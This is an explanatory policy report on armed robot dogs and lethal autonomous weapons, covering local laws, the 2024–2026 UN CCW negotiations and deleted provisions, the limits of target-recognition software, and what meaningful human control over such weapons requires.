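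San Francisco came close to giving its police advance permission to kill with robots. A California law of 2021 requires police to get elected local officials to approve their policies on military equipment, including robots. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that would have let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and the threat outweighed any other available option. Senior officers would have had to authorise such use. The police department said it planned to use explosives and had no plans to put guns on its robots, which ran on wheels or tracks. After a week of protests the board prohibited lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

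The supervisors who voted for the policy had a reasonable case. If someone is shooting hostages and officers cannot get close, a robot may be the only way to stop the killing. Outside such emergencies the case is much weaker. Police usually justify lethal force by an immediate threat to someone's life, whereas soldiers can shoot a person for belonging to an enemy force. An operator in another building is not under threat, and if only the robot is in danger, police can wait. A city could limit the use of armed robots to attacks in progress, though officers would have to judge from a robot's camera whether the attack was still going on.

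The Massachusetts proposal went further and covered private citizens as well as the police. Legislators introduced it in 2023 as "An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies," with support from Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. It would have banned making, selling or operating an armed robot, with exceptions for the military, its contractors and police bomb disposal. Police would also have needed a warrant to send a robot into a home whenever an officer would need one to enter. The bill expired without passing when the legislative session ended in 2024.

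Such a law would strengthen the 2022 pledge at its weakest point by letting prosecutors act against individuals who ignore the terms of sale. It would do nothing about armies, which neither the letter nor the bill does much to restrict. In 2025 North Dakota passed a narrower law that extended its rules on stalking and harassment to cover the use of robots.

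## What the United Nations talks have produced

Company pledges and local laws do little to restrain armies. States discuss rules for armies at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, held under the CCW, where decisions require consensus. They have adopted no text there that deals with legged robots as a class. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a weapon's function matters, not its appearance.

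### From 2013 to 2023

In 2013 the CCW parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. One, which the Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes, is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Another is that risk assessment should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying these weapons. The principles are very general and not binding. A government could accept all 11 and still field a robot dog that selected its own targets, as long as a person was responsible for what it did.

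Countries found it much harder to agree on anything firmer. Every five years the CCW parties hold a Review Conference, where they can start work on a new protocol. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* that many countries wanted a ban at the December 2021 conference, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those opposed. In May 2023 the expert group adopted a report under which states must ensure that these weapons comply with their legal obligations throughout the weapons' life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Later that year the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, which let opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there should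 be one.

### The text of September 2026

The group met formally for 30 days on this task between 2024 and 2026. On the last evening, Friday 4 September, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The delegates reached consensus overnight. Their text is not binding, but The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that it could lead to treaty negotiations.

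The chair outlined the text a few days later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text begins with the definition in paragraph 25, discussed earlier. Just before the adoption, the chair said for the record that a robot still fits this definition if a person names only a class of targets and the robot chooses among them.

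Human Rights Watch notes that the text restricts weapons that cannot comply with international law. According to the ICRC, the July draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. This prohibition seems to have survived in some form, because on the last day Turkey listed the same paragraph among those that use the word "must". It would bar commanders from sending a robot dog into a crowded building if they could not tell whom it might shoot, though the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks already covers much of this. Nothing suggests that the group added the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people.

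The text requires human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and sets out how people are to exercise them. The order of the words may matter a good deal. The ICRC described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control", whereas the chair and Turkey later spoke of "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses the later order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". A government could then argue that software keeping a robot dog within one street counts as control, and that the commander's decision to release it counts as human judgment. Human Rights Watch still reads the text as requiring human control. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued in the September debate for keeping the term "human control" because it helps determine who is legally responsible for a war crime.

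Turkey joined the consensus based on its own interpretation of these rules. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, it said the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. It also said the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised, including for "self-protection". Under that interpretation, an army could let a robot dog shoot at people who tried to seize or disable it, without an operator approving the shot.

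**Testing and responsibility.** The July draft called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The adopted text contains measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, and it requires that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. It also has a part on responsibility and accountability, which the chair had shortened on 3 September to avoid "interfering in internal matters". If a robot dog shot a man who was surrendering, each state would therefore have considerable freedom to decide how to investigate the commander, operator and programmers.

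### What states removed

On 3 September the chair publicly deleted a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia, which had paraded its own four-legged robots in May, wanted the text to address the risks of transferring autonomous weapons and of their ending up in the wrong hands. The American delegate praised the draft's overall balance that day but said it still had to state the law accurately.

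The larger cuts came in a closed session. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* summarises a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the report, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about 10 lawyers, spent about 15 hours revising the text. RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, cites the same report and adds that the UN switched off its cameras and that small delegations could not keep up with the amendments. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not comment. Austria publicly complained about fundamental last-minute changes by "a few delegations", which supports the general account.

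The table combines the deletions that Human Rights Watch, Fakti.bg and the United Nations transcripts describe. The right-hand column gives examples of what each provision could have meant in practice.

| Removed | Possible effect on an armed robot dog |
|---|---|
| Predictability | Users could foresee how it would behave in a smoky stairwell, not only on a test range |
| Reliability | Its makers would have to show that it rarely mistook a pipe for a rifle |
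| Explainability | Investigators could find out why it had marked a particular man as armed |
| Traceability | Records would show which robot found the target, what the operator saw and who approved the shot |
| Design and development | Duties would begin when engineers decided, for instance, what the robot does after losing its signal |
| The paragraph on manufacturing | States might have had to stop companies from building robots that could not meet the rules |
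| International law other than humanitarian law | Human rights law would count if border guards used the robot in peacetime |
| Ethical considerations | An army would have to ask whether a machine should choose people to shoot, even if the law allowed it |
| A person's check of certain targets identified by AI | An operator might have had to confirm the target before the robot fired |

Of the provisions lost, the human check is probably the most important for robot dogs. It reportedly covered only certain targets, so it might not have applied to every shot. But it came closest to a rule that would let software suggest a person as a target but require a human check before an attack.

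Traceability matters most for packs of robots. When one robot finds a target and another fires, a reliable record may be the only way to establish whether the operator approved an attack on the right person. The deletion of predictability matters less, because people must still be able to understand the weapon's expected effects. The loss of reliability is harder to make up for, because an army could test a robot dog and learn that it often misidentified people, and the text would give no standard for deciding whether it was accurate enough.

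The reference to ethics would have been hard to apply to a particular robot. The narrower scope may also make little difference within the CCW, which is a treaty about armed conflict. Leaving out design and development is odder, since the 2019 principles already mention both.

Some of the cuts were arguably reasonable. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in the paragraph on predictability and explainability as agreed terms of humanitarian law. A strict duty to explain every decision might also rule out recognition software that works well but that even its makers cannot fully explain. However, the Pentagon's own AI principles include "traceable" and "reliable", so the United States is unlikely to have objected to those aims themselves. Its objection fits better with its general preference for national rules, which other governments cannot enforce.

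The deletions matter because the next round of talks will start from this text, and states that want the provisions back will have to persuade the countries that removed them. The deletions do not change current law, because the July draft was not binding either.

### The General Assembly vote in October

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. An ICRC statement reported by Anews gives 163 votes in favour but not the number of votes against or abstentions.

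The committee had approved a milder resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That resolution asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". Seven more states supported the stronger request, although attendance also affects these totals. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution a month later by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

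Support in the Assembly has been high from the start. The committee's first resolution on the subject, in November 2023, received 164 votes in favour, with 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Support has grown more clearly in the CCW. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted a record 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. But the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, and a majority in the CCW cannot overrule an objection.

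### The Review Conference in November

The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it for a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Russia blocked the agenda the same day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

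The seven states that had proposed a new protocol in October wanted the parties to agree on it within a year. This was also the timetable that campaigners had requested in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Løvold reports that about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, while a clear majority backed a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The slower plan then became weaker in stages:

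- **Thursday evening:** Delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft proposed a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law. According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- **Friday night:** The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
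- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** The text was now to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- **By 3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. In September, Russia had told the preparatory meeting that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

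The American role is less clear. Løvold blames both countries in the headline, but diplomats who spoke to The Guardian distinguished between them. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian report, they accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The United States still did not want to commit itself to a binding protocol. Another summary, from RBC-Ukraine, says the United States suggested spending five years agreeing on a mandate. The best reading is that Russia blocked the word "negotiate" and that the United States was content with the result.

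Antena 3 also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had been among the 42 parties that declared themselves ready to negotiate in 2025, so that declaration did not necessarily mean a country would accept binding rules. China, by contrast, was among the countries that said they supported a new protocol or were open to one.

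### What the new mandate allows

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

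The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the long argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a treaty in 2024. The word "instrument" does not rule out binding rules. A CCW mandate to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions led to a binding protocol in 2003. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because those words would have settled some of the content. Without them, the group could fulfil its mandate with a list of good practices that left an army free to use a robot dog that selects people as targets.

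Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026 but said the path to one was "still open". The new mandate gives her view some support, since its goal is the instrument itself, while the previous mandate's goal was only elements of one.

Critics think the parties have mostly given more time to states that don't want rules. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called the decision to hold more talks "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold argues that Russia and the United States kept a veto over any later move to binding rules. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

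Nakamitsu is right that the mandate permits a treaty, but the critics seem right to doubt that there will be one by 2028. Russia gave no sign in November of changing its position, and Turkey said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Either country could block a protocol alone, so a non-binding document looks more likely.

### Consensus and other routes to a treaty

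The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. A single party could block a ban on robot dogs that select people as targets, even if 127 others agreed to it. A party can also object at every stage, from the agenda to the mandate and the final text. The threat of an objection is often enough to win concessions. In November, the majority gave up one demand after another in the hope of getting Russia and the United States to agree.

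The rule has advantages. A text that Russia, China and the United States all accept is more likely to affect the armies that have armed robot dogs than one they reject. Britain also values the military and technical expertise in the CCW. States that want stricter rules can use the veto too. In 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol that would have restricted cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. States that had already banned these weapons by another treaty thought the protocol too weak, and it failed. Supporters of strict rules on autonomous weapons could likewise refuse a text in 2028 that merely made existing practices look respectable.

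The 70 parties that favour negotiations are enough to call a conference under Article 8 of the CCW, but that conference would probably also decide by consensus.

States have twice negotiated a weapons ban outside the CCW. After CCW talks failed to produce a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, which they signed in December 1997. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, and the participants adopted a ban 15 months later, in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch reminded the November conference that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

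These precedents show that a determined group of countries can move quickly and write strict rules, but they offer less hope of restraining countries that stay out. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and in 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions could also point to thousands of civilians those weapons had killed or maimed. Armed robot dogs have no known victims, so a campaign against them would have to rely on the wider risks of autonomous weapons, including drones.

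The General Assembly, which can start negotiations by vote, is the other obvious forum. Its 193 members include countries outside the CCW, such as Egypt. In November, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several non-parties from the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's first meeting on the subject, in May 2025. Russia calls discussion outside the CCW counterproductive and would probably boycott any resulting treaty.

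Moving now would also lose the chance to test China's apparent openness to a protocol. Supporters of a treaty would probably do better to spend the two years preparing a strong text, and to say beforehand that they will take it elsewhere if one or two countries block it. Iran, North Korea and Syria, for example, blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a consensus conference in March 2013. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week.

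## Can a robot dog tell a fighter from a civilian?

The UN group's text sets no standard for how reliably an autonomous weapon must recognise its targets. Public tests suggest that current software is good at finding people close to the camera and fairly good at spotting a gun in a clear picture. But a robot dog that fired at people on its own would also have to judge each time whether the law allowed an attack on that particular person, and no public test seems to show that current software can do this.

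### Detecting, recognising and judging

Software can detect a person just by finding a human shape in the picture. To recognise a possible fighter, it must also detect a weapon or a uniform. Judging whether soldiers may lawfully attack that person now is much harder, because it depends on what the person is doing and on facts the camera may not show.

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) describes a simple rule for detection and recognition. The weapon would treat every body-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection as an enemy soldier. Everyone in this table could match that rule.

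| Person near a firearm | Lawful target? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier advancing with a rifle | Yes | Membership of the enemy's forces |
| Enemy soldier putting the rifle down to surrender | No | A clear intention to surrender |
| Enemy soldier lying wounded beside a rifle | Not if too badly hurt to fight | Ability to fight, rather than the wound itself |
| Army medic with a rifle for self-defence | No | Medical role, and how the medic uses the rifle |
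| Villager guarding a house | Not unless taking a direct part in the fighting | What the villager is doing, and sometimes why |

The law prescribes no fixed signal for surrendering, according to DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat even a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. It adds that a soldier laying down a weapon may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it and fire.

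A robot would also have to deal with fake surrenders. Sparrow points out that if it always spared people with raised hands, fighters could raise their hands when it arrived and start fighting again when it left. This would be a particular problem for a robot dog working alone, since it cannot take prisoners.

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the law protects soldiers who "clearly" express an intention to surrender, so a robot needs to recognise actions, such as dropping a rifle and raising both hands, rather than infer what a soldier is thinking. This is a good answer for the clearest cases, but as evidence that machines can already recognise such actions, Wood cites 2015 reports about what South Korean sentry guns could supposedly recognise. No public test of surrender recognition appears to give error rates.

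Soldiers do surrender to machines when human operators are watching. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered after encounters with drone units in the winter of 2026. Operators kept the soldiers in view and guided them towards Ukrainian positions.

A wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target, so software could not rule someone out as a target just by recognising blood or a missing limb. Wood also stresses that the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot attacking a trench cannot be expected to notice a wounded man as easily as an infantry soldier standing over him. Wood uses this point to defend weapons with limited sensors, but the users of a robot dog would have less excuse than the pilot, because a robot dog in the same room as a wounded man is close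 enough to see and hear him.

A medic may wear the same uniform as nearby soldiers and carry a light weapon to defend patients. *A next-generation protective emblem*, by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, proposes marking protected people with an emblem that different sensors could detect across several frequencies. This could help a robot recognise them in the dark, although fighters could copy the signal, as they can misuse a red cross today.

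The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief acting for personal gain keeps legal protection from attack, while one acting to help the enemy can lose it for as long as the theft lasts, even though a camera would record the same scene in both cases.

Wood suggests that where fighters wear no uniform, the weapon should treat everyone as a civilian until it has conclusive evidence that they are taking part in the fighting, such as a person pointing a gun at friendly troops. This rule is far safer than attacking anyone armed. It would miss some lawful targets, including lookouts and people planting bombs, but an army can reasonably accept that. The robot would still have to work out where the gun was pointing and who was in front of it.

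Correctly judging who is a lawful target might not be enough. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, an American writer and former soldier. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, but a weapon programmed to attack lawful targets might have.

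### A low and shaking camera

The Vision 60 stands less than 70 cm high, so a garden wall or a parked car can block its view of a person's hands. This can hide the details that matter most, such as a rifle, a bandage or a gesture of surrender. An adult soldier can often see over such obstacles.

Walking makes a robot dog's video worse. *Omnidirectional Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes video from a robot dog 40 cm high that could move at up to 2.5 metres per second. The images shook with its steps, and motion blur and uneven exposure made it harder to follow people and objects. *Panoramic Multimodal Semantic Occupancy Prediction for Quadruped Robots* (2026) measured the vertical shaking on another robot and traced it to the feet hitting the ground. *OmniTrack++* (2025) reports that the camera also pitches and rolls.

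Software trained on steadier video may cope badly with severe camera movement. *Monocular Person Localization under Camera Ego-motion* (2025) notes that most learned models for estimating a person's position were trained on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes without movement this severe. In one of the paper's tests, a Unitree Go1 robot dog followed a walking person over rough grass for six minutes.

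The footage in these studies shows ordinary people in places such as lawns, pavements and campus roads, with nobody shooting or hiding from the robot. It is good evidence of the camera problem but not of how often an armed robot would misidentify someone. An army could reduce the shaking by stabilising the sight or making the robot stand still before it identifies anyone.

*Concealed Handgun Detection using WiFi Signals* (2026) lists poor light, bad weather and objects blocking the view as limits on ordinary cameras. A thermal camera can find a warm body at night and through some kinds of smoke. However, it records heat rather than colour, so it may not show the uniform pattern, medic's red cross or white cloth that would help the robot tell who the person is.

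### What recent tests measured

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of detection software on military footage. The test set contained 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles. Drones and ground cameras recorded the videos in France and Norway, sometimes in snow or rain or with trees in the way. The developers had trained the software only on civilian images.

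The best program scored 29.3% for average precision, a measure that combines how many objects the software finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts only if the software marks the object's position closely enough. The score therefore does not mean that the program missed 71% of the people.

On a stricter version of the measure, every program without extra training scored at least 58% for people who appeared large in the picture, but none reached 10% for small objects filmed from the air. A robot dog would therefore probably detect someone across a room much more reliably than someone at the far end of a street.

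An army could expect better results than these if it trained the software on its own footage, which Liezenga and colleagues consider crucial. But the test covered only detection, with everything sorted into "person" or "vehicle", and they say a human operator would have to assess the threat. Their description of the footage does not mention smoke, darkness or people surrendering.

Results for visible weapons look better. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) tested a weapon detector on 2,191 images not used to train it. The detector found 90.2% of the weapons, and 94.3% of its alerts were correct. A robot dog with the same miss rate, about one weapon in ten, might fail to detect an attacker. The detector also didn't have to identify who was holding the weapon or why.

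About four in five of the test images contained a weapon. In an inhabited town, most of the people a robot dog encountered would be unarmed, so the share of correct alerts could be much lower.

### Why most alerts could be wrong

In an invented example, a robot dog sees 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are fighters. Its software classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians correctly. It therefore flags 19 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians as fighters, so about 72% of the people it flags are civilians.

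The result changes completely if 500 of the 1,000 are fighters.

| | 20 fighters, 980 civilians | 500 fighters, 500 civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 19 | 475 |
| Civilians flagged | 49 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 72% | 5% |
| Fighters missed | 1 | 25 |

The software is equally good in both places. In the town, there are so many civilians that even a small error rate produces more false alerts than there are fighters to find. If *p* is the share of fighters, *d* the share of fighters flagged and *f* the share of civilians flagged, the share of flags that are wrong is:

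*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

The software could flag only one of the town's 980 civilians, about 0.1%, if just 5% of its flags were to be wrong. That error rate is about 50 times lower than the 5% of civilians wrongly flagged in the example. A test on a battlefield full of soldiers would not show whether the software could achieve it.

The weapon detector from the surveillance study would have the same problem. In 1,000 new images with only 20 weapons, it would find about 18 of them and raise about 43 false alerts, so roughly 70% of its alerts would be wrong, compared with under 6% in the test. These estimates assume that each armed image in the test contained one weapon and that false alerts were equally common in all the images.

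The complete surveillance system should do better than this because it raises an alert only after several video frames give the same result. This removes errors caused by momentary blur, but it helps much less when a pipe looks like a rifle in every frame.

A program's errors can also cluster in particular places. It might be accurate in open country but often wrong in a market where people carry brooms and poles. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to find such patterns, in which an AI model groups and describes a classifier's mistakes. The method identified problems deliberately added to non-military images. It grouped military images by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. An army may therefore know a program's average error rate without knowing where it errs most often.

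The invented example makes the software look better than it might be in practice, because it treats all 20 fighters as lawful targets. Some of the 19 fighters the software flags might be wounded or trying to surrender. An operator who had to approve every shot would need to reject shots at those people as well as at the 49 civilians.

### Arkin's argument and the replies

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thinks a robot can risk holding its fire, compares robots with real soldiers rather than with a perfect standard. Soldiers may shoot too soon out of fear or take revenge out of anger, but a robot has neither emotion. If a robot obeyed the law more often than soldiers do in the same situation, using it would save some of the people the law protects, even if it made mistakes.

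Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, replied in a 2010 article quoted by Wood that no robot or AI system had the properties needed to tell combatants from civilians. Even a robot that never panics can shoot a farmer if its software mistakes a hoe for a rifle. Devitt cites later work by Sharkey and Peter Asaro for the broader objection that autonomous weapons cannot follow the reasoning the law demands or adapt when morally important facts change.

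The ICRC argues that deciding who is protected involves judging a person's status, conduct and intentions, which nobody can reduce to numbers in a target profile. The user of an autonomous weapon would also have to make this judgement when activating it, before knowing whom it will find.

Wood argues that an imperfect robot could still be the lawful choice. In one imagined case, an army wants to destroy an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An autonomous drone with a gun would recognise the soldiers' uniforms but would probably kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the army should choose the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

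The disagreement is partly about what counts as an attack. Wood says the army is attacking the building, so the cleaners' deaths are incidental harm, which the law permits within limits. The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and shoots someone as a separate attack that must comply with the law. On that view, a commander who expects the drone to pick out cleaners expects it to attack civilians.

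Wood's conclusion also depends on the alternative being a bomb. If the army could send a remote-controlled robot dog, the duty of precaution would favour doing so, because the operator might recognise the mop and spare the cleaner. Arkin's argument has the same limitation, because a remote operator is out of danger too.

People also disagree about how well a robot would have to recognise surrender. Sparrow sets out three possible standards: the performance of real soldiers, that of soldiers who take every reasonable care, and near perfection. Arkin defends the first, which makes sense if the main aim is fewer wrongful deaths. But Sparrow argues that an army owes surrendering soldiers no less care when it sends a robot, which is a good reason to prefer at least the standard of a careful soldier.

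Arkin is right that soldiers' actual mistakes matter. A fair test would send soldiers, remotely operated robots and autonomous robots into the same buildings, where some people are armed, some wounded and some surrendering, and compare the mistakes each group makes. Without such results, Arkin's argument supports testing autonomous robots much more than using them.

### What recent AI progress changes

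Sharkey's 2010 claim is now too sweeping about what AI can recognise. Image software has improved greatly, and even results from early 2025 quickly become outdated. For example, *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

Newer models can also describe what is happening in a scene. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) studied models' mistakes by asking, for example, whether a person beside a wall was holding something. Software that can answer such questions reliably might detect that a soldier had dropped a rifle and was helping a wounded friend. This weakens the ICRC's claim that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender, which is based on the assumption that a machine works from a general target profile.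 Sparrow also accepts that a sufficiently advanced machine could in principle recognise surrender.

Researchers have begun to test whether language models respect the law of targeting, as in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). The law protects soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight, but a model that can state this rule would still have to detect that a soldier behind a wall was wounded.

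Better AI cannot recover facts that no sensor recorded or stop an enemy from faking surrender. It could reduce false alerts in a town, but an army would have to measure the improvement there, where most people are civilians.

The most capable models also need a lot of computing power. If they run in a distant data centre, a jammed robot dog must rely on smaller software on board. Devitt describes a similar problem with a drone that normally checks its target with its own camera, other intelligence and a human operator. If it loses contact and has only the camera, it may no longer have good enough grounds to attack and may have to withdraw. Jamming therefore leaves a robot with less information in the situation where an army has the strongest reason to let it fire alone.

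Ukraine's combat footage includes video of surrenders, which could help train recognition software, but much of the footage shows people from above rather than from a robot dog's height. Yurii Myronenko, the inspector general of Ukraine's defence ministry, told UNITED24 Media that AI recommends targets and the operator decides.

### Drones and tanks as targets

Military machines are usually easier to recognise than fighters, and the classification stays correct for longer. A tank remains a military object even if its driver is frightened or confused. Wood points out that an incoming missile can only be hostile. The ICRC also considers objects such as tanks and warships much easier to tell apart from civilian ones, but it warns that a weapon designed to target soldiers' pickup trucks might attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

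Mistaking one type of military vehicle for another is often less serious than misidentifying a person. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected 303 pictures of military vehicles under branches, nets and other camouflage. Most were close-ups, and the vehicles generally remained easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart. If software confuses two enemy armoured vehicles, the target is still lawful, whereas confusing a medic with a rifleman can lead to an unlawful killing.

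Wood accepts that certain anti-tank weapons could still mistake farm or construction machinery for armoured vehicles. Both sides may use the same model of tank, and small drones can be civilian. A robot dog's shotgun could also hit someone behind a low-flying drone, even if the software had identified the drone correctly.

An autonomous robot dog that attacks tanks would also need a firm rule about when to stop. If the crew climb out wounded or with their hands up, the robot is facing people again, and its ability to recognise a tank gives it no basis for shooting at them.

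## Does human approval amount to control?

Armies and manufacturers usually answer doubts about recognition software by pointing to the operator, who can reject a wrong target before the robot fires. This safeguard depends on what the operator can see, how long they have to look, and whether they keep checking after the software has been right many times in a row. An operator who approves every target the software marks has in effect let the software choose whom to shoot.

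### What meaningful human control demands

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises the principle as requiring that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them.

Human control is not "meaningful" if the person is present but has little influence over the result, or too little information to use that influence well. The usual example is someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The United States prefers the term "judgment" but agrees about this case. Its delegation to the UN group, quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh's *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button"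 to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgment.

To control an armed robot dog, an operator must first understand both the scene and the machine. They have to see a person's hands as well as the box labelled "armed", and know how often the software mistakes a pipe for a rifle at that distance. A 2018 report by the UN group, quoted by Devitt, recorded a similar view that operators should know the weapon's characteristics and have enough reliable information to make "conscious decisions". The operator also needs time to compare the label with the picture, and the power to refuse, which a reject button does not provide if their commander treats every rejection as a failure.

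Most definitions also cover people other than the operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four common elements, drawn from earlier reviews: training and clear information, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, thorough testing, and accountability from the weapon's design to its retirement. A good control tablet could supply the information and the means to intervene, but testing and accountability depend on people who may never see the robot in use.

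### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing, to give engineers something more precise to design for.

*Tracking* means that the whole system, including the robot and its operator, responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The test is whether the attack would stop if the facts changed, for example if children walked into the street or the man put his rifle down.

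A system can give the right answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures in its training data had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Recognition software on a robot dog might similarly learn to associate fighters with rubble, and seem accurate until it labelled a rescue worker in the rubble a fighter. An operator could correct this mistake by examining the picture, but not from the label alone.

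*Tracing* means that one can follow the robot's actions back to at least one person, at some stage from design to use, who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold them responsible. That person does not have to be at the controls when the robot fires. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. A commander who sends out a robot known to fail to recognize white flags is similarly responsible when it shoots someone who is surrendering.

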